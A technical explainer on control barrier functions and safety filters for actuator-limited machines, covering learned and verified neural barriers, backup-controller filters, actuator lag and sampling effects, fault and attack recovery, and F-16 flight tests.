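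| | Learned barrier | Hand-designed barrier | Predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary states without saturation | 99.00% | 78.68% | not measured |
| Mean saturation risk on the boundary | 1.75 | 4.99 | not measured |
| Worst risk found | 15.19 | 29.50 | not measured |
| Safe runs, no nominal command | 99.62% | 78.68% | 99.06% |
| Safe runs, standard controller | 99.62% | 80.28% | 99.54% |
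| Safe runs, aggressive controller | 99.02% | 80.28% | 99.44% |
| Volume of the safe set, relative to the learned one | 1 | 53.87 | 0.08 |

A large set is not enough by itself, because the drone must also be able to stay inside it. The hand-designed set is 54 times as large as the learned one, but the drone cannot avoid leaving it from a fifth of its boundary states. Predictive control is about as safe as the learned barrier, but its set is only a twelfth as large. Of the three, the learned barrier best balances size and safety, although its figures come from one training run that Liu and colleagues selected out of five.

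### Why 99 per cent is not a proof

A set is not invariant if, at even one state on its boundary, no admissible command can stop the barrier from falling. The 1 per cent of sampled states left out of the 99 per cent figure are such states, so the learned set is not invariant. A smaller set inside it may be invariant, but the training does not identify one.

The worst risk is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues gave the critic extra samples and time, and the highest value it found was 15.19. Like the cruise-control solver, the critic climbs from particular starting points, so the true maximum may be higher.

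Each run starts at a random state inside the set and ends just after the drone first reaches the boundary, so it tests only one contact. In a longer flight, the drone may reach the boundary many times. If each contact independently had the 0.38 per cent chance of failure seen with the standard controller, about 32 per cent of flights with a hundred contacts would end in failure.

### Verifying a neural barrier

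A proof has to cover the states between the samples. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions to prove for a barrier network on a bounded region. Every state outside the constraint set must have a negative barrier value, and every state with a non-negative value must satisfy the barrier inequality for some command in the box U. The second condition takes the supremum over U, so a barrier that meets both conditions is valid for the limited actuators.

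Such questions are hard. *BaB-prob* (2025) notes that verifying a neural network exactly is NP-hard, so no known method avoids very long computations in the worst case. Earlier work on neural barriers often used general logical solvers, which can handle only small networks. Vertovec and colleagues instead compute bounds that are slightly too pessimistic but cheap:

1. Take a small region of states. Going through the network layer by layer, enclose each unit's curved response between two straight lines. The result is an upper and a lower affine bound on the barrier over the whole region.
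2. Bound the barrier's gradient, which the inequality also needs. The gradient is a product of one factor per layer, and McCormick's relaxation turns bounds on two factors into affine bounds on their product. For example, if p ≥ p_0 and q ≥ q_0, then pq ≥ p_0 q + q_0 p − p_0 q_0.
3. Add certified bounds on f and g, and combine everything into bounds on the barrier inequality.
4. If the lower bound is non-negative, the inequality holds throughout the region. If the result is inconclusive, divide the region and try again.

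A small example shows why both the bounds and the divisions matter. For x' = x + u, with u between −1 and 1, take h = 0.81 − x² and α(h) = h. With the most helpful command, and for x between 0 and 0.9, the inequality becomes

0.81 + 2x − 3x² ≥ 0.

The crudest bound adds the lowest values of the separate terms. Over the whole range this gives 0.81 + 0 − 2.43 = −1.62, which is too low to prove the inequality. Repeatedly halving the inconclusive intervals proves it after four rounds, with five intervals. A straight-line bound proves it without dividing the range, because the expression is concave and so lies above the line that joins its end values of 0.81 and 0.18. For a network the lines fit less well, and some division is usually necessary.

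A verifiable set may also have to be a little smaller than the largest one. In the example, with h = 1 − x², the expression falls to exactly zero at x = 1, so the crude bound for the last interval is always slightly negative and the halving never ends.

Vertovec and colleagues report that their method verifies larger networks than the logical solvers can. It also works for most smooth activation functions, such as the tanh used in the 2022 quadcopter barrier, whereas earlier methods that divide the problem in this way handled only ReLU barriers.

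*Closing the Loop* (2026), on verifying systems with neural controllers, describes the same combination of bounds and divisions as the basis of state-of-the-art verifiers. Such a verifier can divide a problem by region of states and also by whether a particular ReLU unit is on or off. It stops when it has proved every part or found a counterexample in one of them. The parts are independent, so a graphics processor can work on many at once.

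Faster bounds make larger networks easier to verify, but a large number of state variables remains a problem. Halving the range of each of ten variables once gives 1,024 regions, and halving each range three times gives about a billion. Any correct verifier, however fast, would have to reject the 2022 barrier, because one per cent of its sampled boundary states violate the condition.

### Choosing among the methods

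| Method | Size of the safe set | Scale | Strength of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping-distance formula | Largest possible for the car | Chains of integrators with one actuator | Complete, by hand |
| Input-constrained CBF | Depends on the chosen α functions | Two and five states in the 2021 examples | Complete if the final condition holds, which the published check does not prove |
| Reachability | Largest possible, apart from grid error | Six or seven states | Complete, apart from grid error |
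| Sum of squares | Limited by the degree of the polynomials | Polynomial systems with few states | Complete, by an algebraic identity |
| ReLU barrier | Union of several sets | Four states in the 2026 example | Depends on numerical searches along the boundary |
| Learned barrier, tested on samples | 95% of the largest set on a small problem | Ten states | None |
| Learned barrier, formally verified | Limited by the network and the margin that the bounds need | Limited by network size and number of states | Complete for the model |

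For a machine whose main danger is failing to stop in time along one direction, the formula is probably the best choice because it gives the largest set and takes almost no computation. For systems with up to about six states, reachability also gives the largest set, and it doesn't depend on a good guess at the α functions.

For larger machines, the most promising approach is to train a barrier first and then verify it. Vertovec and colleagues note that their verifier can be used in a training loop, with the states that fail added back to the training set. Unlike a critic that searches uphill from sampled states, a verifier can also establish that no counterexamples remain. But the designer has to train the barrier to satisfy the inequality with a margin, because a valid barrier that only just satisfies it may be impossible to certify.

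## Backup controllers that obey the limits

A program can check whether a car can still stop before a wall by simulating the stop from the car's current distance and speed. It doesn't need a formula for the stopping distance. The backup set method builds a safety filter from such simulations. The filter tests each state as the machine reaches it, so the designer doesn't have to write down the inner safe set in advance.

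The method goes as follows:

1. Before the machine runs, choose a backup set, h_b(x) ≥ 0, which is a small part of the constraint set, and a backup controller k_b. The controller's commands must always lie in U and must keep the system in the backup set once it is there.
2. At every control step, simulate the machine for T seconds from its current state x, with the backup controller in charge. Call the simulated state after θ seconds φ(θ, x).
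3. Check that the simulated machine never violates the constraint and ends in the backup set.
4. Find the command in U that is closest to the learned controller's proposal and keeps this escape available.

The states that pass the check satisfy

h(φ(θ, x)) ≥ 0 for every θ from 0 to T, and h_b(φ(T, x)) ≥ 0.

These states form an inner safe set because the backup controller can keep the machine inside it. If the backup controller takes over, the machine follows the simulated path into the backup set and stays there.

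For the car with a braking limit of 2.5 m/s², the backup controller brakes fully and then holds the car still. The backup set contains the states in which the car is at rest in front of the wall. At 20 m/s the simulated stop takes 8 seconds and 80 m, so the check succeeds from 100 m and fails from 70 m. (The published theorems assume a smooth backup controller, so a real one would ease off the brakes gradually near standstill.)

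For the last step, the filter has to know how the present command affects the simulated path. It computes this from the sensitivity matrix ∂φ/∂x, which it integrates along with the simulation. In the car's case, the gap after θ seconds of simulated braking is d − vθ + 1.25θ². If the car applies u instead of full braking, the gap predicted for a given moment on the clock shrinks at a rate of θ(u + 2.5). The barrier inequality for that moment is therefore

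θ(u + 2.5) ≤ α(h(φ(θ, x))).

The table shows the result at 100 m and 20 m/s, with h = d and α(h) = 0.5h.

| Time into the simulated stop | Predicted gap | Highest acceleration allowed now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 m | No limit |
| 2 s | 65 m | 13.8 m/s² |
| 4 s | 40 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 6 s | 25 m | −0.4 m/s² |
| 8 s | 20 m | −1.25 m/s² |

The last row is the strictest, so the car has to brake at 1.25 m/s² or more. The stopping-distance barrier gives the same limit, but here the filter computed it by simulation.

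The command also appears in every row after the first, although it does not appear in the rate of change of the gap itself. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) prove in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* that this always happens under mild assumptions, so position constraints do not need a higher-order barrier.

### Why the filter always has an answer

If the car brakes fully, it does exactly what the simulation predicted, so none of the predicted gaps changes. With u = −2.5, the left side of the inequality is zero in every row, and the right side is never negative inside the safe set. Similarly, for any machine, the backup command satisfies the inequalities along the path. For a suitable α_b, it also satisfies the one at the end, because the backup controller keeps the system in the backup set. The backup command lies in U, so the bounded QP always has at least one solution.

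Any command that satisfies the inequalities keeps the state in the safe set, where the next QP has a solution for the same reason. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) calls this recursive feasibility. Filters built on an arbitrary h lack this property, which is why the headway filter had an admissible command at 70 m and none a moment later.

Gacsi and colleagues track the predicted state a fixed number of seconds ahead rather than at a fixed clock time, so the backup command satisfies the inequalities only if α is suitable. For the car at 80 m and 20 m/s, the gap six seconds into the simulated stop is 5 m and shrinking at 5 m/s. Full braking violates the inequality with α(h) = 0.5h, which allows only 2.5 m/s, but satisfies it with α(h) = √(5h), which allows 5 m/s.

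The backup controller may never drive the machine. At 100 m the car brakes half as hard as the backup controller would, and with more room it follows whatever command the network outputs.

### Clipping inside the simulation

A backup controller may clip its own commands, because the simulation then includes the clipping. Gacsi and colleagues show this on a system with one state,

x' = x³ + u, with u between −0.5 and 0.75,

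which has to stay between −1 and 1. Their backup controller is clip(−x³ − 0.5x). Where the clip has no effect, the motion is x' = −0.5x, which leads back to zero. The backup set extends to about 0.22 on either side of zero, and the controller stays within its limits there.

Above x = 0.59, the controller commands more than the actuator can deliver. At 0.7 it commands −0.69, but the actuator delivers only −0.5. This still gives x' = −0.16, so the simulated state returns to the backup set, but more slowly than in the linear design. At 0.85 the clipped command gives x' = 0.11, so the simulated state moves outward and the filter does not classify 0.85 as safe. With a four-second horizon, the safe set runs from about −0.90 to 0.79.

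The backup method excludes every state from which the clipped controller fails, whereas an ordinary filter whose output the program clips afterwards ignores clipping when calculating which states are safe. With h = 1 − x², α(h) = 0.5h and a nominal command of zero, the ordinary filter applies only −0.40 at x = 0.8, where even −0.5 can no longer stop x from rising. Clipping begins only after x has risen further.

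However, Gacsi and colleagues do not allow clipping inside the backup set, because their proof that the set is invariant relies on the linear motion, which clipping would change.

### Braking with unequal friction

Many earlier designers found backup sets by physical intuition and did not always verify that the sets were invariant. Gacsi and colleagues give a general construction. In its simplest form, it requires as many actuators as states and an invertible g:

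1. Choose a resting point x* inside the constraint set, where the command that holds the machine still is strictly within the limits.
2. Choose a stable linear motion x' = A(x − x*), and compute the command that would produce it, g⁻¹(−f + A(x − x*)). Clipped to the limits, this is the backup controller.
3. Solve AᵀP + PA = −Q for P, where Q is any symmetric positive definite matrix, such as the identity. Every ellipsoid (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*) ≤ c is then invariant under the linear motion.
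4. Shrink c until the ellipsoid lies inside the constraint set and the command needs no clipping anywhere in it.

A faster linear motion requires larger commands, which shrinks the region without clipping and the backup set with it. For machines with fewer actuators than states, the construction instead makes selected outputs linear, such as the angle of an inverted pendulum. In the pendulum simulations, the torque limits were −0.75 and 1.25, so on one side the motor could hold the pendulum still only up to about 49 degrees. The backup filter kept the pendulum safe from both starting points, while a standard filter with clipped output reacted later and failed to ensure safety.

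Their main application is braking a truck whose left wheels are on good road and whose right wheels are on a slippery surface. The simulated truck weighs 8,850 kg and starts at 25 m/s. Its left wheels can deliver 18 kN of braking force and its right wheels 6 kN. Full braking would stop the truck in about 115 m, while limiting the left side to 6 kN to match the right would double that distance. But full braking also turns the truck, with an initial angular acceleration of 0.49 rad/s². The constraint caps the yaw rate, the speed at which the truck turns about its vertical axis, at 0.08 rad/s. It also limits the side-slip angle, which is the angle between the direction the truck points and the direction it moves, to 0.04 radians.

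The researchers compared three controllers:

| Controller | Side-slip and yaw rate | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum braking | Far outside the limits | Shortest |
| Standard filter, clipped afterwards | Smaller, but still outside the limits | Longest |
| Backup filter | Within the limits | In between |

Clipping after the filter was therefore worse than the backup method on both measures. The backup filter also needed the smallest steering corrections from the simulated driver.

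The method requires a resting point where no actuator is at its limit, and the truck has no obvious one. Driving straight at constant speed puts the brakes at their limit of zero force, since they cannot push the truck forward. Gacsi and colleagues instead use a state of steady deceleration whose side-slip angle depends on the steering. This works only if the driver steers slowly and the side-slip angle stays within the constraint, which by their formula means steering angles of up to about 5 degrees.

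The truck's guarantee is also weaker than the general theorem. The backup set involves the side-slip angle, which the brakes do not control directly, so the proof for linear motion does not cover this set. The researchers instead checked its invariance by plotting it at several moments of the simulated run. The filter also assumes constant steering during each simulated escape, which is partly why they kept the horizon to 0.1 seconds. The results support the design for this manoeuvre, but they do not prove that the truck is safe in others.

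### Weak backups and unchecked moments

A weak backup controller makes a backup filter more restrictive than the actuator limits require. If the car's backup brakes at only 1.25 m/s², the simulated stop from 20 m/s takes 160 m, and the filter intervenes much earlier even though the brakes are as strong as before. A short horizon has a similar effect. With T = 5 seconds, the car is still moving at 7.5 m/s when the simulation ends, so the filter rejects a speed of 20 m/s even a kilometre from the wall. Chen and colleagues compared the safe sets obtained from backup policies with those from reachability and sum-of-squares methods, and found that a good backup policy often comes close to the largest possible set.

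*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies another reason these filters are cautious. They usually check whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed, not whether the learned controller would stay safe if it carried on. If the network is about to steer around an obstacle but the backup can only brake in a straight line, the filter may force the car to brake even though the swerve would have been safe.

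To enlarge the backup set, Chun and colleagues compute the states from which a polynomial controller can safely reach the original set, and give conditions under which these states become a new, larger backup set. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) aims to expand the set while the machine runs.

The simulation also needs a model of the machine. If a car's real brakes are weaker than its simulated ones, its safety may depend on a stop it cannot make. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the method to uncertain model parameters, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends it to errors in the estimated state.

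Finally, the theorem requires the inequalities to hold at every moment of the simulated escape, but a program can check only finitely many moments. *SafeSpace* (2026) points out that this relaxes the definition of the safe set, so the filter may accept a state from which the escape fails between two checks. For example, a car swerving at 20 m/s travels 2 m between checks 0.1 seconds apart, so the checks could miss a collision with a lamp post.

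Stricter inequalities at the checked moments can close this gap, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains. In the example, no moment is more than 0.05 seconds from a check, and the distance to the post changes by at most 1 m in that time. If the filter requires 1 m of clearance at every check, the simulated car cannot hit the post between checks.

### A learned backup policy

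*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) addresses weak backups by training the backup controller. Its method, PS2-RL, starts with a small base set around a resting point and a linear controller that provably keeps the machine in that set. A network, called the safe-arrival policy, is trained to bring the machine into the set from outside. The reward is β^N if the machine arrives safely in N steps and zero if it violates the constraint first. With β = 0.99, the reward is 0.61 for arriving after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100, so the network learns to arrive quickly but gives priority to arriving safely.

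The backup network needs no separate verification, because if it handles a state badly, the simulated escape fails and the filter excludes that state from the safe set. Poor training therefore shrinks the safe set without making it unsafe, a safeguard that a learned barrier function lacks.

A second network then learns the task. Its last layer is the backup QP, which projects each proposed command onto the set of commands that keep the escape available. The training signal passes back through this projection.

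The harder of two test tasks uses a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables: three for position, three for velocity and four for orientation. The quadrotor has to track a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 m while staying below a ceiling at 3 m. The reward is a negative tracking cost, so Yun and colleagues report errors relative to the loop. No safe controller can reduce these errors to zero, because part of the loop is above the ceiling. They trained each method ten times and tested each resulting policy in 1,000 episodes.

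| Method | Position error | Velocity error | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.59 m | 0.78 m/s | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 1.34 m | 1.69 m/s | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding, another backup method | 1.99 m | 4.07 m/s | 100% |
| CBF-RL with its filter kept on | 3.71 m | 5.27 m/s | 100% |
| Soft actor-critic, high penalty | 1.14 m | 2.24 m/s | 99.9% |
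| Soft actor-critic, low penalty | 1.00 m | 1.88 m/s | 47.3% |

The learned backup had less than half the position error of the hand-designed one. It could recover from 84 per cent of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60 per cent for the hand-designed backup. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69 and 36 per cent. The CBF-RL filter tracked poorly, partly because its higher-order barrier could correct thrust but not rotation.

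The safety results alone are weak evidence for the value of a proof, because a high penalty with no guarantee also kept 99.9 per cent of episodes safe, with a worst violation of 4 mm. PS2-RL's stronger result was combining its guarantee with the best tracking in the comparison.

When the researchers removed the projection layer from the final policy after training, no episode was safe. When they instead added the layer to a network that had trained without it, every episode was safe, but tracking was 41 to 45 per cent worse. This does not contradict the finding by Markgraf and colleagues that a filter inside the policy can hinder training, because they compared it with a filter in the environment rather than with training without a filter.

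The safety theorem covers any task network, even an untrained one. It assumes that the model is exact and deterministic, that the run starts inside the safe set, and that the filter enforces the exact inequalities. In practice, the program checks each escape at 101 moments, and Yun and colleagues rely on regularity conditions and a fast enough control rate to cover the time in between. The derivation also assumes that the simulated path depends smoothly on the starting state. This may not hold here, because the backup switches from a network to a linear controller at the edge of the base set, and the two may give different commands there.

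The recovery rates and tracking errors, by contrast, are estimated from samples. The proof does not depend on them, but the quadrotor will perform worse than expected if they are too optimistic. Without the proof, 10,000 safe episodes would bound the average failure rate of those ten policies at about 0.03 per cent.

A machine with a good processor can handle the computation. With one ceiling, the QP has 110 inequalities and each decision takes 0.62 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card. Adding two walls raises these figures to 312 inequalities and 0.82 milliseconds. The number of inequalities does not grow with the number of states, but the computation needed for the sensitivity matrix grows roughly with the cube of the number of states. Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on hardware.

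### Limits on combinations of state and command

A fixed box U cannot describe every actuator limit. For example, a motor's power is its torque times its speed, so a power limit allows less torque at high speed. An ordinary QP that includes this limit may again lack recursive feasibility.

Gacsi, Kiss and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Mixed State-Input Constraints with Multiple Backup Control Barrier Functions*, extend the backup method to such limits. They write each one as H(x, u) ≥ 0 and insert the backup command, which gives a function of the state alone:

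h(x) = H(x, k_b(x)).

The filter then requires the simulated escape to keep every such h non-negative, so that the backup command always respects the limits. It also requires the command that the machine applies now to satisfy H(x, u) ≥ 0. Inside the safe set, the backup command meets both requirements for all limits at once, so the requirements cannot conflict. If every H is affine in u, the problem is still a QP.

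They tested this on an inverted pendulum with an angle limit of 1.75 radians, torque between −1.1 and 1.2 N·m, and power between −0.7 and 0.2 W. The backup controller cancels gravity and slows the pendulum exponentially, so the program can compute the pendulum's path from an exact formula instead of simulating it. From an angle x₁ and an angular speed x₂, the pendulum comes to rest at x₁ + x₂/0.7. If it starts at 0.5 radians and moves outward at 1 rad/s, it would stop at 1.93 radians, past the limit, so the filter excludes that state.

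The backup filter kept the pendulum within all six limits from both starting points. With a higher-order barrier that included the torque and power limits in its QP, the QP became infeasible, and the pendulum then exceeded both limits.

With this method the backup controller no longer needs a clip, because the safe set includes only states from which the controller's unclipped commands stay within the limits. The safe set is smaller as a result. In the system x' = x³ + u, the unclipped backup stays within the limits only up to x = 0.59, whereas the clipped one can recover from x = 0.79.

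## When the real limits differ from the assumed ones

A safety proof holds for one admissible input set U, which the designer takes from a data sheet, a model or a test. The real actuators may be weaker, slower or less reliable than assumed.

If the real actuators can carry out every command in U and the filter only outputs commands in U, the proof still holds, because the machine applies exactly the commands the filter outputs. If the actuators can't carry out some command in U, the filter may output that command and the machine will apply a different one, which may leave a deficit.

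The barrier may still be usable. Let M_real be the largest value of a·u that the real actuators can supply. If M_real ≥ b at every state in the set, h is still a valid CBF, and the designer only has to correct the limits in the QP. If M_real < b at a boundary state, no filter can keep the set invariant, and the designer needs a smaller set.

Actuators that are stronger than assumed cause no harm as long as the filter keeps its own commands inside U. If the filter doesn't, safety depends on how the proof used U. A proof that relies only on the barrier inequality covers any delivered command that satisfies it, however large. Other proofs also need a limit on how harmful a command can be. For example, suppose x' = −x + u, with u between −1 and 1 and the constraint x ≤ 2. At x = 2, x decreases at a rate of at least 1 under every command in U, so the designer can prove safety without a filter.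 If the motor is replaced with one that has a range of ±3 and the old bound is removed, a network that keeps outputting 3 drives x past 2 towards 3. The input-constrained CBF of Agrawal and Panagou also depends on such a limit, since each of its steps is based on the most harmful command in U.

### Weaker or slower brakes

The stopping-distance barrier for a car that can brake at up to 5 m/s² is h = d − v²/10. It allows a speed of 10 m/s at 10 m from the wall, where the car can stop in time only by braking fully at once. The table shows what happens from that state if the real braking limit differs from the assumed one.

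| Real brakes | Distance needed to stop | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s², no delay | 10 m | 0 |
| 4 m/s², no delay | 12.5 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 5 m/s², delay of 0.3 s | 13 m | 5.5 m/s |
| 4 m/s², delay of 0.3 s | 15.5 m | 6.6 m/s |

A delay of 0.3 seconds lowers the safe speed more here than losing a fifth of the braking force, although a test of maximum force would not reveal the delay. For a car with both faults, the largest safe speed at 10 m is 7.8 m/s.

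Simulations that start from easy conditions would also fail to reveal that the brakes are weaker than assumed. If the car approaches from far away at 10 m/s and the filter uses α(h) = 0.5h, the required braking peaks at about 2.5 m/s², so brakes limited to 4 m/s² deliver every command exactly.

### Limits that vary with speed, voltage or friction

If a limit depends on a variable that the filter already tracks, such as speed, the designer can replace the fixed set U with a state-dependent set U(x). The QP hardly changes, because the limits are ordinary numbers once the state is known. The barrier does change, since it has to account for the limits at every state the machine passes through while it recovers. For brakes whose greatest deceleration at speed s is b_max(s), the stopping distance becomes

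D(v) = ∫ s/b_max(s) ds, from s = 0 to s = v,

and the barrier is h = d − D(v). If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² above 10 m/s and 5 m/s² below it, a car at 20 m/s needs 47.5 m. Assuming 5 m/s² throughout would give 40 m, which is unsafe, and assuming the worst case of 4 m/s² would give 50 m, which is safe but slightly too cautious.

Battery voltage and road friction are harder to include because the car's position and speed do not determine them. Both can also fall during the manoeuvre, so the designer has to use the lowest friction the car could meet before it stops and the lowest voltage the battery could reach, rather than the present values. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s, 10 m from the wall, can just stop in time if the road allows braking at 5 m/s², but not if the road ahead allows only 4 m/s².

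Assuming a worst-case limit reduces performance, but assuming a limit with no margin means the safety proof can fail if the actuator is slightly weaker than expected. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* reports a stress test over 16 variations of the model, separate from the runs on the nonlinear equations. The filter kept the two-wheeled robot safe every time, while the same controller with clipped output and no filter failed every time, at the earliest after 1.34 seconds. But when the safe torques and the motor's range barely overlapped, a motor 1 per cent weaker than its data sheet specified could not have produced a safe torque.

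### Lag and delay

An actuator with a lag approaches its command gradually. If B is the braking that the car receives and B_c the braking that the filter commands, a simple model is

B' = (B_c − B)/τ,

where τ is the time constant. From an unbraked start, the stopping distance is then approximately v²/(2b_max) + vτ − b_max τ²/2. With τ = 0.3 seconds, a car at 10 m/s needs 12.8 m, almost as much as with a pure delay of 0.3 seconds. But if its brakes already deliver 2.5 m/s², it needs only 11.3 m. At 12 m from the wall the second car can stop and the first cannot, although both have the same distance and speed. No function of distance and speed alone can tell them apart, so the barrier has to include B as a third state variable.

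Adding the actuator's state puts the command one derivative further from the constraint, so the filter needs a longer chain of higher-order barrier conditions. In *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025) treat the command u as part of the state and use the QP to compute its rate of change, or a higher derivative, ν. The original barrier inequality then becomes a constraint on the enlarged state, and its derivative contains ν. A single QP enforces safety and the limits on u, and the command cannot jump.

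They tested it only in simulation, on a vehicle that steers around a circular obstacle at constant speed. Their definition also lets ν take any value. If a real actuator has a fixed rate limit, ν is limited too, and the designer must check again that some allowed ν satisfies the inequality at every state. Autenrieb and colleagues keep each command within a box around the previous one. This respects a rate limit at each step, but it does not show that later steps will have a solution either.

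For a pure delay, the controller can apply the barrier to a predicted state instead of the current one. Molnar, Alan and colleagues (2022), in *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control*, do this for an automated truck. The controller uses the current state and the commands it has already sent to predict where the truck will be when a new command takes effect, and it treats model errors as a disturbance. Suppose the car with the 0.3-second delay is 13 m from the wall at 10 m/s and has sent no braking commands. The controller predicts that the car will be 10 m from the wall, still at 10 m/s, when a new command takes effect. That state is on the boundary, so the filter commands full braking now and the car stops at the wall. In the truck simulations, prediction worked better than ignoring the delay or treating it as another disturbance.

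### Commands held between samples

A digital filter holds each command until its next reading, so the state may move far enough in the meantime that the command no longer satisfies the barrier inequality.

With weak actuators, even a small violation can be permanent. Take x' = x + u again, with u between −1 and 1 and the largest inner safe set, x ≤ 1. With h = 1 − x and α(h) = γh, the filter allows the state to approach the boundary at a rate of γ(1 − x). If it holds that command for T time units, the state moves by γ(1 − x)(e^T − 1), so it crosses the boundary whenever

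T > ln(1 + 1/γ).

The longest safe interval between readings is 0.69 time units with γ = 1, but only 0.095 with γ = 10. If γ = 10 and the interval is T = 0.1, the filter allows u = 0.1 at x = 0.9, which takes x to 1.005 by the next reading. No admissible command can then return x to the safe set.

Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, examine the common belief that fast sampling makes violations small. Let L_k be the Lipschitz constant of the controller (the most that its command can change per unit change in the state), λ the largest size of L_g h, and B the fastest speed at which the state can move. The state drifts by at most BT between readings, so

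h' ≥ −α(h) − L_k λBT.

With α(h) = γh, this is the earlier bound for a deficit, and h cannot fall below −L_k λBT/γ. The possible violation therefore shrinks in proportion to the sampling period, if the constants also hold in the slightly larger set. This supports the belief, but only for a machine that can carry out the commands. In the example above, the actuator cannot keep the state inside any larger set, so the bound does not apply.

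They also show how to avoid the violation altogether. Like Kolathaya and Ames, they add a term proportional to L_g h to the command. Their term is L_g hᵀ/ε, where ε is a tuning parameter. If L_g h is nonzero on the boundary and the sampling is fast enough, the original set is invariant. The theorem does not account for actuator limits, so the actuator may be unable to supply the extra effort. The cruise-control simulation is weak evidence about real cars because its rule requires a gap of 1.8v², or 347 m at the lead car's speed of 13.89 m/s, and the published constants make the added term only about 0.012 newtons for a car of 1,650 kg.

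Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2025), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Incorrect Relative Degree Assumptions*, include the actuator limits and calculate a safe sampling period. They shrink each barrier by a small amount d, so that the filter protects h ≥ d and the original set has a margin. For α(h) = γh, the sampling period must satisfy

T ≤ (1/L) ln(1 + Lγd/(L_π λB)),

where L_π is the Lipschitz constant of the filtered controller and L that of the machine's motion. Both L and B grow with the largest admissible command. A machine that applies larger commands than the designer assumed moves further between readings, so this is another proof that stronger actuators can break if the filter does not hold its commands inside U.

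Their simulation moves a point along a line, with position p, speed v and acceleration between −2 and 2. The nominal command is always −1, and the barrier is h = 1 − p² − 2v². Since L_g h = −4v, the command doesn't affect h' when the speed is zero, and the filter lets any admissible command through. In continuous time this lasts only an instant. But if the point is at rest at p = −1, on the boundary, and the filter holds −1 for a hundredth of a second, h falls to −0.0003. Even at 10,000 readings a second, the filtered command chattered, switching rapidly back and forth, and the point left the set.

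Brunke and colleagues replaced the barrier with two overlapping ones, chosen so that the command always affects at least one of them. At 10,000 readings a second, shrinking them by 0.0002 and 0.0007, on a scale where h is at most 1, was enough for the proof, and the simulated point stayed inside. At 100 readings a second, the proof required so much shrinking that the QP had no solution. Without shrinking, the runs looked much the same as before but had no guarantee. On a real quadrotor with 60 readings a second, the single barrier led to oscillation and violations, while the pair kept the quadrotor within its limits.

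Chattering also requires more from the actuators. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, by Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, includes a simulation with a nominal command of −0.1. A filter that received a reading every millisecond produced commands from −3.20 to 2.04, and the system still left the safe set. Switching to a backup controller wherever L_g h was close to zero removed both problems. So did rotating the safe set by 30 degrees, which moved those states away from the point where the system settled.

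### Faults and attacks

A failed actuator may deliver nothing, but an attacker who controls an actuator can make it deliver the worst command within its range. The difference is large even in the earlier two-actuator example, where a = (2, 1) and the limits are ±1.

| Condition of the actuators | Largest a·u that the filter can rely on |
|---|---|
| Both work | 3 |
| Actuator 2 is dead | 2 |
| Actuator 2 is under attack | 1 |
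| Actuator 1 is dead | 1 |
| Actuator 1 is under attack | −1 |

To certify the machine for a fault, the designer removes the failed actuator from U and repeats the barrier test. For an attack, the remaining actuators must also cancel the attacker's worst input. If the attacker controls actuator 1, the remaining actuators can't do this at any state where b is above −1.

Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas (2022), in *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees*, assume that the secure actuators can cancel the attack at every state near the boundary. Always assuming an attack is under way would be very restrictive, so their program first checks for signs of one. It estimates the rate of change of h from two readings a millisecond apart and raises an alarm if h is falling too fast near the boundary. This check does not require the command that the compromised actuator carried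 out. In theory, it detects every attack that could push the machine out of the safe set, but it also raises some false alarms. After an alarm, a QP computes commands for the secure actuators alone, and the program keeps using it for the maximum duration of an attack.

In a simulation, a quadrotor of about 4.5 kg had to hover at 5 m while an attacker repeatedly took over one of its four motors for up to 0.934 seconds at a time. Each motor could deliver between −27.7 and 27.7 N. With the alarm, the quadrotor stayed close to 5 m and never tilted by more than 0.3 radians in roll or pitch. Without it, the quadrotor crashed. It also crashed when its controller assumed a permanent attack, even if there was no attack.

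A rough calculation shows why a permanent attack on a motor is much harder to survive than a motor failure. To keep the quadrotor from rolling over, the opposite motor must match the compromised motor's thrust. If the compromised motor produces no thrust, the opposite one must also stop, and the other two can carry the quadrotor's weight with 22 N each. If the attacker runs the motor in full reverse, the opposite motor must do the same, and the other two at full power only cancel this downward thrust, leaving no lift. Recovery therefore depends on the attack being short or using less than full reverse thrust.

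The simulation supports the strategy of detecting an attack and then switching controllers, but it does not confirm the theorem's assumption. The barriers limit height and tilt, whose rates of change do not depend directly on the motor commands, so the designer would need higher-order barriers to check whether three motors can cancel the attack.

### Evidence from hardware

Few published studies test the same filter in simulation and on hardware and report the size and cause of any violation. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent good example. It describes tests on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, during five flights in September 2024. A human pilot tried to break the limits while a filter called Guardrails supervised the commands.

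One test limited the load factor, the multiple of gravity that the pilot feels, to between 0.2 and 4 g. The safety filter only clipped the command to this range. In the designers' model, the load factor N follows its command u with a simple lag, N' = (u − N)/τ. At N = 4, a command of at most 4 cannot make N rise, and the same argument works at the lower limit, so clipping keeps the load factor within both limits. The proof is valid for the model, but the measured load factor overshot the limits by "fractions of a g".

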